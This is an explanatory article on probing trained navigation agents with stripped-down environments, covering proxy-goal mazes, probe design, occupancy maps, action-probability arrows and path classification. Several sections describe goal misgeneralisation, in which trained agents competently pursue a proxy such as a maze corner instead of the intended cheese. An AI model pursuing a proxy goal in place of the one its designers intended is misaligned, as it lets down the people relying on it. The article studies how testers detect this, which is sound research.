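# Testing trained navigation agents in empty and stripped-down environments

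## What a test score leaves unknown about a navigation agent

A navigation agent is a program that steers a body, such as a robot, a video game character or a dot on a grid, through a space towards a target. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward when things go well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. The designers choose the reward but not how the agent earns it, so an agent can score well in a way that nobody intended. One way to find out how a trained agent earns its score is to remove something from the scene, such as the goal, the walls or a landmark, and watch where the agent goes.

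### How an agent learns to navigate

In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) simulated a square box, 300 units on a side, in which an agent had to reach an invisible platform near one corner. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which is everything it can sense at that moment. It consists of 24 numbers, which give the colour and distance of the wall along each of 12 lines of sight. The agent then takes one of four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward ten units or do nothing. The reward is 1 for reaching the platform and 0 at every other step. An episode starts at a random point and ends when the agent reaches the platform or 200 steps have passed.

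The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In this case the policy is a small neural network, which computes a probability for each of the four actions from the current observation and a memory of earlier ones. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

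If γ is 0.99, an agent that reaches the platform on step 20 collects a return of about 0.83, and one that arrives on step 100 collects about 0.37. Training therefore favours quick arrival, although the reward for arriving is always 1. The return depends only on when the agent arrives, not on how it gets there. A strategy, as distinct from a policy, is a short description of how the agent moves that predicts its behaviour in new environments, such as "go to the nearest corner and check for the platform". The network contains no such description, so an observer has to infer one, and the path alone may not be enough to do so. Liu and Borisyuk point out that an agent that checks corners and happens to find the platform at the first one leaves much the same track as an agent that knew where to go.

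An agent that trains in one place can memorise it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents in virtual copies of real houses. When they confined one agent to a single house with a fixed system of coordinates, it reached the goal every time in that house and never in a new one. For this reason researchers usually train agents on many environments, often mazes from a generator, a program that lays out walls at random according to fixed rules. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) generated 1,100 mazes, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and kept the last 100 for testing. The range of environments an agent trains on is its training distribution, and anything beyond that range is out of distribution. The 100 test mazes were new to the agents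 but came from the same generator, so they lay within the range. A good score on mazes like these rules out memorised layouts but leaves other explanations open, as the cheese example below shows.

### The usual scores

The most direct score is the total reward, but different behavior can produce the same total. In the mazes of Dhiman and colleagues, each visit to the goal earned 10 points and each apple earned 1, with a small penalty for touching a wall. The agent had 1,200 steps to reach the goal as often as it could. Without wall penalties, a total of 30 could mean three visits to the goal, or two visits and ten apples.

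Success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. It doesn't account for detours, so researchers often add a measure of path length, commonly SPL (success weighted by inverse path length). A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the agent took. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.5. SPL is the average score over all episodes.

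Agents with similar success rates can have very different SPLs. Wijmans and colleagues trained a "blind" agent, which received the coordinates of its goal and could sense its own movement but not its surroundings. It succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in houses it had never visited. A sighted agent with a depth camera, which other researchers had trained on a larger set of houses, succeeded in 94.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But the blind agent's SPL was only 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the sighted agent. The blind agent travelled farther in large part because it spent most of a typical episode close to a wall, following it around obstacles that it could detect only by bumping into them.

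Here path length showed a difference that success rate did not, but only looking at the paths themselves revealed the wall-following. An agent that sees well but takes needlessly long routes could also get an SPL of 63%.

Dhiman and colleagues designed a score to test whether their agents remembered the maze. After each visit to the goal, the agent started again elsewhere in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. They divided the time the agent took to find the goal the first time by the average time it took to get back. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the agent was using what it had found out. They found no measurable sign of this on the unseen mazes. Yet average reward had gone up when they raised the number of training mazes from 10 to 100, which, taken alone, would have looked like better navigation. They guess that the agents had learned a good general habit of exploring.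 A more specific score therefore helps testers only with questions they have already thought to ask.

### Two strategies with one score

Suppose a simulated mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The maze generator varies the walls but always puts the cheese in the top-right corner, so the strategies "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" lead to the same square. A mouse that is good at finding its way will succeed every time under either strategy, taking the same route and earning the same reward and SPL. Testing it on unseen mazes from this generator won't show which strategy it uses, no matter how many mazes are tested, because the cheese is in the same corner in all of them.

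Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give this situation an exact form. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, which is a different goal that calls for similar behaviour in training. Going to the corner is the proxy here. A maze is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that maze is also optimal for the true goal:

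{policies optimal for the proxy} ⊆ {policies optimal for the true goal}.

Training discourages the agent from pursuing the proxy only if doing so sometimes reduces its reward. In a non-distinguishing maze, pursuing the proxy never reduces reward, so training there does not discourage it.

The problem can arise even if the generator sometimes puts the cheese outside the corner. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the mazes have the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that pursues the corner perfectly then falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. If α is one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 0.001, too small to detect in most experiments. A test on 100 fresh mazes would have about a 90% chance of including no maze with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training. If α is no larger than the margin by which training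 may miss the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy. Training can therefore produce such a policy, but the theorem does not establish how often it does.

An experiment tested this in a similar maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on randomly generated mazes, the agents kept favouring the corner until roughly 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy was a dish that usually lay under the cheese, separating the two in 1% of the training mazes was enough to prevent the error. The same small share of exceptions can therefore be ample for one proxy and far too little for another, and you can't tell which from the score on ordinary mazes.

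In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons, both related to the learning process, why an agent might come to pursue a proxy instead of the true goal. The proxy may depend on features that the network learns more easily, or the agent may succeed at the proxy more often than at the true goal, which makes the proxy quicker to learn from.

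"Go to the top-right corner" is an example of a shortcut, a strategy that earns reward in training by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the goal there. A quicker way through a maze is better called a shorter route. A shortcut can arise even when the reward is correct. The mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, as the designers intended.

If the cheese is moved and the mouse still navigates the maze skilfully but goes to the now-empty corner, its failure is one of goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in the new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse that did this. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders and does nothing sensible. Both failures produce a low score, so a low score on the altered maze needs interpreting as much as the high score did on the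 ordinary ones.

Their smallest experiment, on a grid with one starting square and one goal square, shows how the two kinds of failure can be told apart. A policy that reaches the goal every time on this grid might do any of the following when something changes:

- go to the goal wherever it is;
- go to the square where the goal used to be;
- repeat a memorised series of moves, and behave at random once it starts from a different square.

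To distinguish goal-seeking from rule-following, Langosco and colleagues calculated how probable each path would be if the agent were seeking a particular square, and how probable if it were a "device", their term for a policy that follows a rule without aiming at anything. They count a policy as misgeneralising its goal when its reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation fits its paths better. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for the policy that went to the old goal square and about 0.07 for the one that had memorised its moves. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments, and it requires a prior list of goals that the agent might have. In their bigger mazes, the researchers proposed a plausible goal and checked informally whether the agent's behaviour fitted it.

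### Taking things out of the scene

A probe environment is an environment that a tester builds to tell strategies apart, and not to measure average performance. One maze with the cheese in the bottom-left corner will do. It may be a poor sample of anything the agent will meet in use, and that does not matter, provided the two strategies lead to different places in it. Other probe environments work by removal:

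- The goal. In a goal-free environment the cheese is gone. A mouse that heads for the corner still has somewhere to go.
- Walls. An empty environment has no inner walls or obstacles, though it may still contain a goal. A minimal map keeps just enough wall to leave a single choice, such as two routes to the same goal.
- Hazards, such as enemies or pits. Taking one away is usually a relaxation, a change that makes the task no harder to solve, and some researchers therefore treat failure afterwards as proof of a fault.
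- Cues, such as coloured walls, textures or landmarks. In one version of the box that Liu and Borisyuk built, the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall, and a tester could take that down.

Few published tests use a completely bare room. Most remove one element or shrink the map, and "empty" can describe very different scenes. For example, testers can use a room with a goal but no inner walls to see whether an agent approaches a goal in plain view, or a maze with all its walls but no goal to see where the agent goes without one. Descriptions of these tests should state exactly what the tester removed and kept.

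Animal researchers have removed goals in this way since the early 1980s. In the water maze, which Richard Morris developed and describes in *Morris water maze* (2008), a rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. The rat finds the platform faster over many trials, but a short time does not prove that it remembers the place. Wahlsten, Cooper and Crabbe (2005), in *Different rankings of inbred mouse strains on the Morris maze*, note that habits of movement strongly affect the time. One such habit is "chaining", which *Sex-Specific Adaptations in Alzheimer’s Disease and Ischemic Stroke* defines as swimming in a circle at a fixed distance from the wall. At the right distance, the circle eventually crosses the platform. The experimenter therefore runs a probe trial, in which the animal swims without the platform, typically for 60 seconds.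 A well-trained rat goes to the correct quarter of the pool and crosses the platform's old position repeatedly before searching elsewhere. An animal with no memory of the place would spend about 25% of its time in that quarter by chance, the baseline in *Human neural stem cells restore spatial memory*, a study of mice. The timing of the measurement also matters. In the mouse data of *Pathfinder*, a paper on software for classifying swim paths, the animals searched around the old position in the first ten seconds, while chaining was common over longer stretches. An animal may also do badly because it cannot see or does not want to escape, so experimenters run trials with a visible platform too, though Morris considers it unclear how sensitive that check is.

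Removing the platform may still leave two explanations for where a rat searches. Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton, in *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, trained 16 young rats until they found the platform in four to five seconds on average. The rats might have learned a place in the room, or they might have learned to swim in a certain direction and stop at a certain distance from the wall. For half of them, the experimenters removed the platform and left the pool where it was, and six of those eight went first to the area around the platform's old position. For the other half, they also slid the pool sideways by the length of its radius, so that the old position was still in the water but now lay in the opposite direction. Seven of those eight swam in the direction they had learned and searched a spot where there had never been a platform, so they had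 learned a direction rather than a place. The unmoved pool could not have shown this, because a rat that knew the place and a rat that knew only the direction would have searched the same area.

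## Choosing an environment that separates the possible strategies

Sliding the pool worked because the two explanations then sent the rat in opposite directions. A tester can look for the same property when choosing a scene for a trained agent, and can do most of the work on paper:

1. List the strategies that would explain the training score.
2. For each candidate environment, write down where each strategy would take the agent.
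3. Keep the environment in which these predictions differ most.

Knowing how the agent trained shortens the list of possible strategies. Replaying a memorised route explains a good score only if the layout and starting point hardly changed during training. Holding the first heading explains a good score only if the agent usually started facing the goal with nothing in the way. Crude strategies like these belong on the list until the training records rule them out.

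### An empty room of 11 by 11 cells

Suppose a tester downloads an agent that reliably finds cheese in the top-right corner of its training rooms, but has no record of how those rooms varied. The tester builds an 11-by-11-cell room and puts the agent in the middle cell, facing up. At each step the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A run ends after 60 steps, or sooner if the room contains cheese and the agent reaches it.

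The tester considers an empty room without cheese, the same room with cheese in the bottom-left corner, and a C-shaped room without cheese. To make the C, the tester fills in seven cells of the third row from the top, starting at the right-hand wall. In this plan of it, S is the start, T is the top-right corner, # is the filled-in part and X is the cell just below it at the right-hand wall:

```
. . . . . . . . . . T
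. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . # # # # # # #
. . . . . . . . . . X
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . S . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
```

The memorised route in the table is three moves up, four right, two down and one right. The wall-follower walks ahead to the nearest wall and then keeps the wall on its left.

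| Strategy | Empty room, no cheese | Empty room, cheese bottom left | C-shaped room, no cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top-right corner | Reaches the corner in 10 steps and stays | As without cheese | Goes round the filled-in part and reaches the corner in 14 steps |
| Go up and right | Reaches the corner in 10 steps and stays | As without cheese | Stops at X after 7 steps |
| Follow the wall | Reaches the wall in 5 steps, then circles the 40 edge cells | Comes across the cheese at step 30 | Traces the outline of the C |
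| Keep the first heading | Stops at the top wall after 5 steps | As without cheese | Stops below the filled-in part after 2 steps |
| Replay a memorised route | Traces the route and ends at the right-hand wall, one row above the start | As without cheese | Loses one upward move to the wall and ends one row lower |
| Go to the cheese | No prediction | Reaches the cheese in 10 steps | No prediction |

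In the empty room, "go to the corner" and "go up and right" end in the same cell and can take the same routes. Every shortest route from the middle to the corner consists of five moves up and five moves right, in one of 252 possible orders, and either strategy could produce any of them. A rectangular room has the same problem, because moving up and right still ends in the corner. The tester needs a room where reaching the corner requires a move left or down. In the C-shaped room, the agent has to go two cells left to get past the filled-in part. An agent that only moves up and right never does this, so it stops at X.

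An agent that stops at X may instead be looking for the nearest cell with a wall above it and a wall to its right, which is how the corner looked from close up in training. An agent that goes up and right always ends in such a cell too, whatever the shape of the room, because it stops only where walls block both moves. To separate the two strategies, the tester can put such a cell where the agent must move left to reach it. Starting again from the square room, the tester fills in the top five cells of the fifth column from the left. This creates such a cell seven steps from the start, up and to the left. An agent that looks for the nearest such cell goes there, while one that goes up and right still ends in the top-right corner.

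The length of the run matters as much as the shape of the room. In the empty room, the wall-follower goes five cells up and then five cells right, so it reaches the top-right corner at step 10, as a corner-seeker does. They separate only at step 11, when the wall-follower continues down the right side. A tester who only counted the runs that reached the corner could not tell them apart. Starting the agent facing down also separates them, because the wall-follower then reaches the corner at step 30, while the corner-seeker still needs only 10 steps.

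### Why the empty room cannot test for goal-seeking

The strategy "go to the cheese" describes what an agent does when there is cheese. In a room without any, an agent with this strategy may wander, circle or push against a wall. Even an agent that walks straight to the corner of the empty room might go to the cheese whenever it could see some. To test for goal-seeking, the tester needs to put cheese in the room, somewhere the other strategies don't lead.

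A simple way to compare the rooms is to count the pairs of strategies that predict different paths in each room. The six strategies in the table form 15 pairs. The empty room separates nine of them, because it can't separate the goal-seeker from any of the other five strategies, or the corner-seeker from the agent that goes up and right. The C-shaped room separates ten, and the square room with cheese separates 14. Putting cheese in the bottom-left corner of the C-shaped room would separate all 15.

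The room with the highest count isn't always enough, because an agent may mix strategies. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained and found that it went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Suppose an agent goes to any cheese it can see and otherwise to the corner. In a room with cheese it would look like a pure goal-seeker, and the tester would have to remove the cheese to see it go to the corner. Because the two rooms reveal different behaviour, a tester should use both if resources allow.

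### A maze solver that resembled a known algorithm

The same method works when the candidate strategies are exact algorithms. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that turn a picture of a maze into a picture of the route. These networks learn from correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning. Other researchers had trained them on small mazes without loops, in which the starting cell was always a dead end.

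One algorithm that a maze-solving network called DT-Net might have learned is dead-end filling. This algorithm blocks off every dead end except the start and the finish, then blocks off any new dead ends, and repeats until none remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. Such networks are usually tested on larger mazes, and DT-Net, given enough computation, solved every test maze up to the largest size, 99 by 99. Any correct algorithm would do the same, so this test could not show whether DT-Net used dead-end filling.

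Knutson and colleagues therefore changed the mazes in other ways, first by adding loops. A loop has no dead end, so dead-end filling wrongly leaves it in the answer. DT-Net made the same mistake. Over about 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops, its output agreed with dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. That figure includes mazes without loops, where every correct solver gives the same answer, so some of the agreement reveals little about DT-Net's method. The shared mistake is better evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends, since few other methods would make it.

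The researchers also tested DT-Net on mazes in which the starting cell had more than one open neighbour. Dead-end filling still finds the route in these mazes, but DT-Net's accuracy on the smallest ones fell from 100% to 72%, and it fell further the more neighbours the starting cell had. They concluded that DT-Net had learned dead-end filling only approximately. A seemingly trivial change can therefore make a good probe environment, provided that a candidate strategy predicts that the change won't matter.

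### Recording the predictions first

Almost any path is easy to explain afterwards. If the agent stops halfway along the top wall, a tester who wrote down no predictions could call it a corner-seeker that got stuck, a wall-follower that stalled or an agent that kept its heading. Filling in a table of predictions before the test makes this harder, because only one strategy in the table would have the agent stop there.

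In 2023, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers of an online forum to make such predictions about the maze-solving mouse. The post, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, appeared before the study by Turner, Mini and colleagues, which Turner led. The team had already completed its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions along the way. Turner wanted to guard against hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the answer all along, and to notice real surprises. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Researchers seldom publish failures, so readers may otherwise take a study's existence as a hint that its methods worked.

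The post described the training but left out the test results. The mouse had trained in mazes ranging from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, always starting in the bottom-left corner, with the cheese at a random spot in the 5 by 5 block at the top right. Readers had to predict what it would do when the cheese was elsewhere. The more detailed questions covered only mazes with a decision square, the cell where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. In a maze without one, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker start along the same path.

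Several of these questions separated strategies by the kind of distance that mattered. Readers gave one probability that the mouse would take the cheese more often if it was fewer steps from the decision square, and another that it would do so if the cheese was closer in a straight line. A mouse that plans a route through the corridors should respond to the number of steps, while one drawn to whatever looks close should respond to straight-line distance, even if a wall is in the way.

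The forecasts differed enough to be tested against each other. One reader expected the mouse to go to the cheese if it was within about five squares, and otherwise to head for the top right. Another thought the behavior would depend on the size of the maze, with the mouse taking the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes and going to the top right first in very large ones. A large maze with cheese beside the starting square would help to separate these views. Under the five-square rule, the mouse would go to the cheese, whereas the second reader gave that outcome only a 55% chance. A third reader expected the mouse to wander if the cheese was in the top-left or bottom-right corner, which is harder to check without a definition of wandering.

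Written forecasts also showed where the researchers were wrong. Turner and colleagues had expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was close to the top-right corner, but they found the opposite after accounting for other distances. One reader had given the team's expectation a probability of only 35%. According to the published study, Turner ran one later experiment without first writing down a prediction.

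A commenter on TurnTrout's post noted that when a simple forecast such as "the mouse will go to the corner" fails, the forecaster can choose which assumption to blame and may spare a favourite. The commenter suggested writing down what to expect if an assumption holds and what to expect if it does not. A table of strategies already has this form, since each row gives what should happen if the agent follows that strategy. The tester should also write down what would count as a match, such as staying within one cell of the corner from step 10 to step 60, and which results would mean that the table is missing a strategy.

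### Building probes by hand

One forecaster who replied to TurnTrout described a probe that would work with ordinary cheese positions. The maze has two long branches, both ending in the top right, with the cheese at the end of one. The tester runs the mouse, moves the cheese to the end of the other branch and runs the mouse again. A mouse that can find the route to the cheese from afar takes whichever branch has the cheese. A mouse that heads for the top right and looks for the cheese only once it gets there takes the same branch both times, so in one run it has to go all the way back.

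Both strategies would do well in most training mazes, and the forecaster did not know how often training had included such a layout. The cheese stays in the same part of the maze as in training, so an unfamiliar cheese location can't explain a failure. The two runs also differ in only one respect, which makes the result easy to interpret.

A probe built by hand usually takes little work to build, and the tester knows in advance what each result would mean. But it can separate only the strategies that somebody has thought of. Someone who had never considered that the agent might head for the nearest cell with walls above and to the right would have no reason to fill in part of the fifth column.

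### Searching for probes automatically

In an automatic search, which needs no list, a program generates many environments, runs the agent in them and keeps those that score highest on some measure, often altering the best ones to produce the next batch. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched in a similar way for mazes on which agents did as badly as possible. The agents moved through three-dimensional mazes with a first-person view. Agents of this type had recently matched human performance on average, but the search still found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which they failed to find the goal. Mazes in which one agent failed also caused others to fail, including agents with a very different network design. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps the mazes they trained on, rather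 than a quirk of a single network.

A tester who finds a failure this way knows where to look but not what strategy the agent was following. The results also depend heavily on what the search measures. A search for the lowest reward may return mazes that nobody could solve. Searching for high regret avoids this. Regret is the best possible return in a maze minus the agent's actual return, so an impossible maze has zero regret. A maze with cheese in the corner also has zero regret if the agent is a perfect corner-seeker. Moving the cheese out of the corner raises the regret, so the search tends to find mazes that separate the two goals.

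Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this idea for training. They prove that training an agent to within a small margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret rules out the goal misgeneralisation that training for average return allows. The search is useful to testers because it requires only the true reward, so they don't have to suspect beforehand that the corner matters.

Other searches are designed to find varied environments. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) describes a search that sorts mazes by the number of wall cells, from 0 to 256, and by the average length of a trained agent's path, where 648 means the agent failed to reach the goal. The agent's behaviour varied from run to run, so each average covered 50 episodes. A tester can use the sorted collection to find odd combinations, such as a maze with hardly any walls and an average path length close to 648.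 The agent would be failing in an almost empty room, which needs explaining far more than failure in a crowded maze does.

Running a new search for every agent takes a lot of computation, so reusing the results of one search would help. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using several policies to choose test cases that are difficult, solvable and different from one another. A case must be difficult for several policies, which is meant to exclude cases that trouble only one. Ruderman and colleagues found failures that agents shared, which suggests that this could work. But the excluded cases may include those that reveal how a particular agent works.

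### Starting from one agent's own failures

In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (October 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues take the opposite approach and tailor the environments to a single agent. Their system, WEDGE, looks for conditions under which the agent tends to fail, then generates environments with those conditions. The task is to find a named kind of object, such as a bowl, in a simulated house. They tested DD-PPO, an agent they named after its training method and trained by reinforcement learning in computer-generated houses. They also tested Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on scans of real buildings, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash.

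WEDGE first runs the agent in a set of houses and records measurements of each episode, such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest route. It then gives a language model 15 successes and 15 failures and asks for features of the environment that might explain the difference, each written as a short program. WEDGE calculates each feature for all the episodes and compares the success rate in the third with the lowest values to the rate in the third with the highest. The two rates must differ by at least 10 percentage points, and the difference must reappear, at 5 points or more, in episodes held back for checking. WEDGE also rejects a feature that largely duplicates an earlier one or adds almost nothing to the prediction of success.

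The features that passed differed between the agents:

| Agent | Condition linked to failure | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | The object is visible from few places in its room | 28.5 points |
| DD-PPO | The object cannot be seen from a doorway, among rooms where it is hard to see | 22.5 points |
| Uni-NaVid | The object stays out of sight for most of the shortest route | 37.3 points |
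| Uni-NaVid | The shortest route passes through many rooms | 34.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The object stays out of sight for most of the shortest route | 37.6 points |

These drops are correlations. A house in which the object stays out of sight for most of the way may also be larger or have more doors, and any of these could cause the failures. WEDGE then changes the environment directly, by moving the object within its room, choosing a new start or generating a new layout. Extra training in such houses gives some indirect support for the diagnosis. DD-PPO's success rate rose from 82.1% to 85.4% after one round, compared with 82.4% after the same amount of training in houses chosen only because the agent often failed there. For the other two agents, the advantage over training in houses where they often failed was under two percentage points in the generated houses, which could be chance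 given 655 test episodes for one and 300 for the other. A tester also can't assume that an old diagnosis still fits a retrained agent, because weaknesses can change with training. After one round, Gemini's main difficulty was finding objects in small rooms of large houses.

Uni-NaVid's drop doesn't show which strategy the agent uses. It may walk well towards what it can see but explore poorly, or it may explore well but run out of time on complicated routes. To tell these apart, a tester could keep the house, start and route fixed and move the object a short distance, so that it comes into view early in one version and late in the other. If success hardly changes, visibility was probably not the cause.

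WEDGE selects environments for training, and a tester would want different ones. It runs the agent five times in each candidate environment and keeps those where the agent succeeds two or three times, because the agent learns little from houses where it always succeeds or nearly always fails. The ideal environment for telling two strategies apart is one where one strategy always succeeds and the other always fails, but this filter would discard it whichever strategy the agent followed. A tester who borrows the method should keep the search for weak conditions and leave out the filter.

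## Measuring behaviour when there is no score

In a room without cheese, an agent can neither succeed nor fail, so success rate and SPL do not apply. The tester has to describe the agent's movements instead. The safest approach is to save the agent's position, direction and action at each step of every run, along with the probability that its policy gave to each possible action. The tester can then calculate summaries that nobody had thought of before the run.

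### Where the agent goes

The simplest summary is an occupancy map, which counts how often the agent was in each cell. In the empty 11-by-11 room, a 60-step run from the middle gives 61 positions, counting the start. Three of the strategies discussed earlier would produce these figures:

| Strategy | Different cells visited | Share of run beside a wall | Share of run in the most visited cell | Final cell |
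|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top-right corner (five moves up, then five right) | 11 | 92% | 84% | Top-right corner |
| Follow the wall | 45 | 92% | 3% | Bottom-right corner |
| Keep the first heading | 6 | 92% | 92% | Middle of the top wall |

Distance to the walls doesn't distinguish these agents, since all three spend 92% of the run beside a wall. The wall-follower's apparent goal depends on when the run ends. Its final cell suggests that it was looking for the bottom-right corner, but if the run had ended ten steps earlier, the final cell would have suggested the top-right corner. A tester who records final positions should therefore also check whether the agent had stopped moving.

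A single number can express how widely the agent ranged. If p is the share of the run that the agent spent in a given cell, the entropy of its position is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum covers every cell it visited. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of cells. This is about 2.3 for the corner-seeker, 42 for the wall-follower and 121 for an agent that spends equal time in every cell.

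Occupancy maps from several starting points can reveal an agent's habits. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) compares these maps across six stages of training. The agent settled into a stable route after four or five stages. It appeared to join the same habitual paths from different starting points, even after the reward had moved.

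Starting the agent from several cells also helps the tester interpret its headings. The tester can draw a line from each starting cell to the cell the agent occupies a few steps later. The lines converge on a place if the agent has learned that place, and they are parallel if it has learned a direction, as the rats in the displaced pool had.

Comparing an agent's headings in different parts of a room can show where a missing element matters. Govoni and Romanczuk (2026), in *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, trained simulated agents to find a hidden patch in a bare square room with four distinguishable walls. They used an evolutionary method, which tries many variations of a network, instead of reinforcement learning. Up to five other agents shared the room during training. Some walked straight to the patch and others wandered at random, so the trained agent could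 learn to steer by the walls, follow the others or do some of each.

The researchers then tested each trained agent alone, and again with one other agent sitting on the patch. They divided the room into regions and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the agent's headings in each region between the two tests. The divergence is 0 if the agent heads in each direction as often in one test as in the other. Measured in bits, it is 1 if the two tests have no headings in common.

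Travel time did not capture all the differences. Two agents could lose equally little time when alone, even though being alone changed one agent's path far more than the other's. Some agents took much the same paths across most of the room in both tests but could not cover the last stretch to the patch without the other agent. An average over the whole room would make the other agent's presence seem almost irrelevant in these cases.

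Govoni and Romanczuk sorted the agents into three groups. Individual navigators were less than 120 time steps slower when alone. Followers barely moved when alone and ended more than 400 units from the patch. The remaining agents were hybrids. The researchers chose both thresholds by looking at histograms of the results, so the label means little for an agent close to a threshold.

### What the agent would do in every cell

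A path shows the agent's behaviour only in the cells it passes through. If the policy has no memory, the tester can place the agent in each cell, read its action probabilities and draw an arrow for the most likely action. In the C-shaped room, for example, the arrows just below the filled-in part would point left for a corner-seeker and right for an agent that only goes up and right.

An arrow for the most likely action looks the same whether that action has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* therefore uses arrows that combine the probabilities:

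horizontal part = P(right) − P(left)

vertical part = P(up) − P(down)

If an agent goes up with probability 0.6, right with 0.3 and left with 0.1, the arrow extends 0.6 up and 0.2 to the right. A long arrow means a clear preference, but a short one is ambiguous. An agent that goes left half the time and right half the time has an arrow of zero length, and so does one that always stands still.

The diagram also includes cells that the agent may never reach, where its behaviour may not matter. The diagram works less well for agents like those of Liu and Borisyuk, which can face in any direction and remember earlier observations. Such an agent may act differently in the same place depending on which way it faces and how it got there, so the tester would need a separate diagram for each direction, each with a stated history, such as the first step of a run.

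Action probabilities can also separate policies whose paths look alike. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Autonomous Microrobot Navigation and Intervention in Simulated Blood Capillaries* (2026), researchers trained simulated microrobots to find the source of a chemical, then compared how each policy responded to a range of changes in concentration. The policies fell into 11 groups, and robots of every size appeared in nearly every group.

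### Normalised path probability

The joint probability of a path, which is the product of the action probabilities along it, is an obvious measure of how strongly an agent tends towards the cell at the end, but it falls as the path gets longer. If the agent takes each step with a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is about 0.35 for a ten-step path and about 0.015 for a 40-step path, even though its preference at each step is equally strong.

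Normalised path probability, which *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* uses, removes this effect of length. It is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path:

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For the ten-step path this is the tenth root of 0.35, or 0.9, and for the 40-step path it is also 0.9. The study colours each cell of a maze by this value to map where a corner-seeking mouse tends to go. The mouse has five actions, so a policy that chose randomly among them would score 0.2 on every path.

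A path can have a high normalised value even if the agent rarely takes it. Suppose nine steps each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has a probability of 0.01. The normalised value is 0.63, although the agent completes the path less than once in 100 runs. The unlikely step may well be at the decision square, so the tester should also report the lowest probability along the path.

The definition also assumes that there is only one shortest path, which is true in a maze without loops, but the empty room has 252 shortest paths to the top-right corner. Suppose a corner-seeking agent chooses at random between up and right whenever both bring it closer. It reaches the corner in ten steps every time, but the normalised value of any one path is only between 0.54 and 0.71, because the agent divides its choices among many paths.

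In an open room, the tester can calculate the probability that the agent arrives at a given cell, counting all paths. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 in the starting cell. At each step, it divides each cell's probability among the neighbouring cells according to the agent's action probabilities there. For this corner-seeker, the probability in the corner is 1 after ten steps.

### Sorting whole paths into types

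An average over many runs can combine quite different behaviours, so some researchers classify each path as a whole. Liu and Borisyuk sorted the paths in their simulated water maze into five types:

- direct, where the agent goes to the platform with hardly a detour;
- indirect, where it gets there after a few detours;
- corner test, where it tries a corner first and then corrects its course;
- circling, where it loops round the box like a chaining rat;
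- stuck, where it barely leaves its starting point.

The researchers turned each path into a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, colouring each spot on the path from white to red according to how long the agent stayed there. They labelled 100 to 200 pictures of each type by hand and used them to adapt an existing image classifier. On a separate set of labelled pictures, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when it only had to separate stuck and circling paths from the other three types.

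Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents in each of seven versions of the box, which differed in their wall colours and posters. They tested every agent at eight points during training, always from the same 100 random starts, which gives 8,000 paths for each version. In one version, average performance got worse late in training, and the classifier showed that this was because some agents had become completely stuck.

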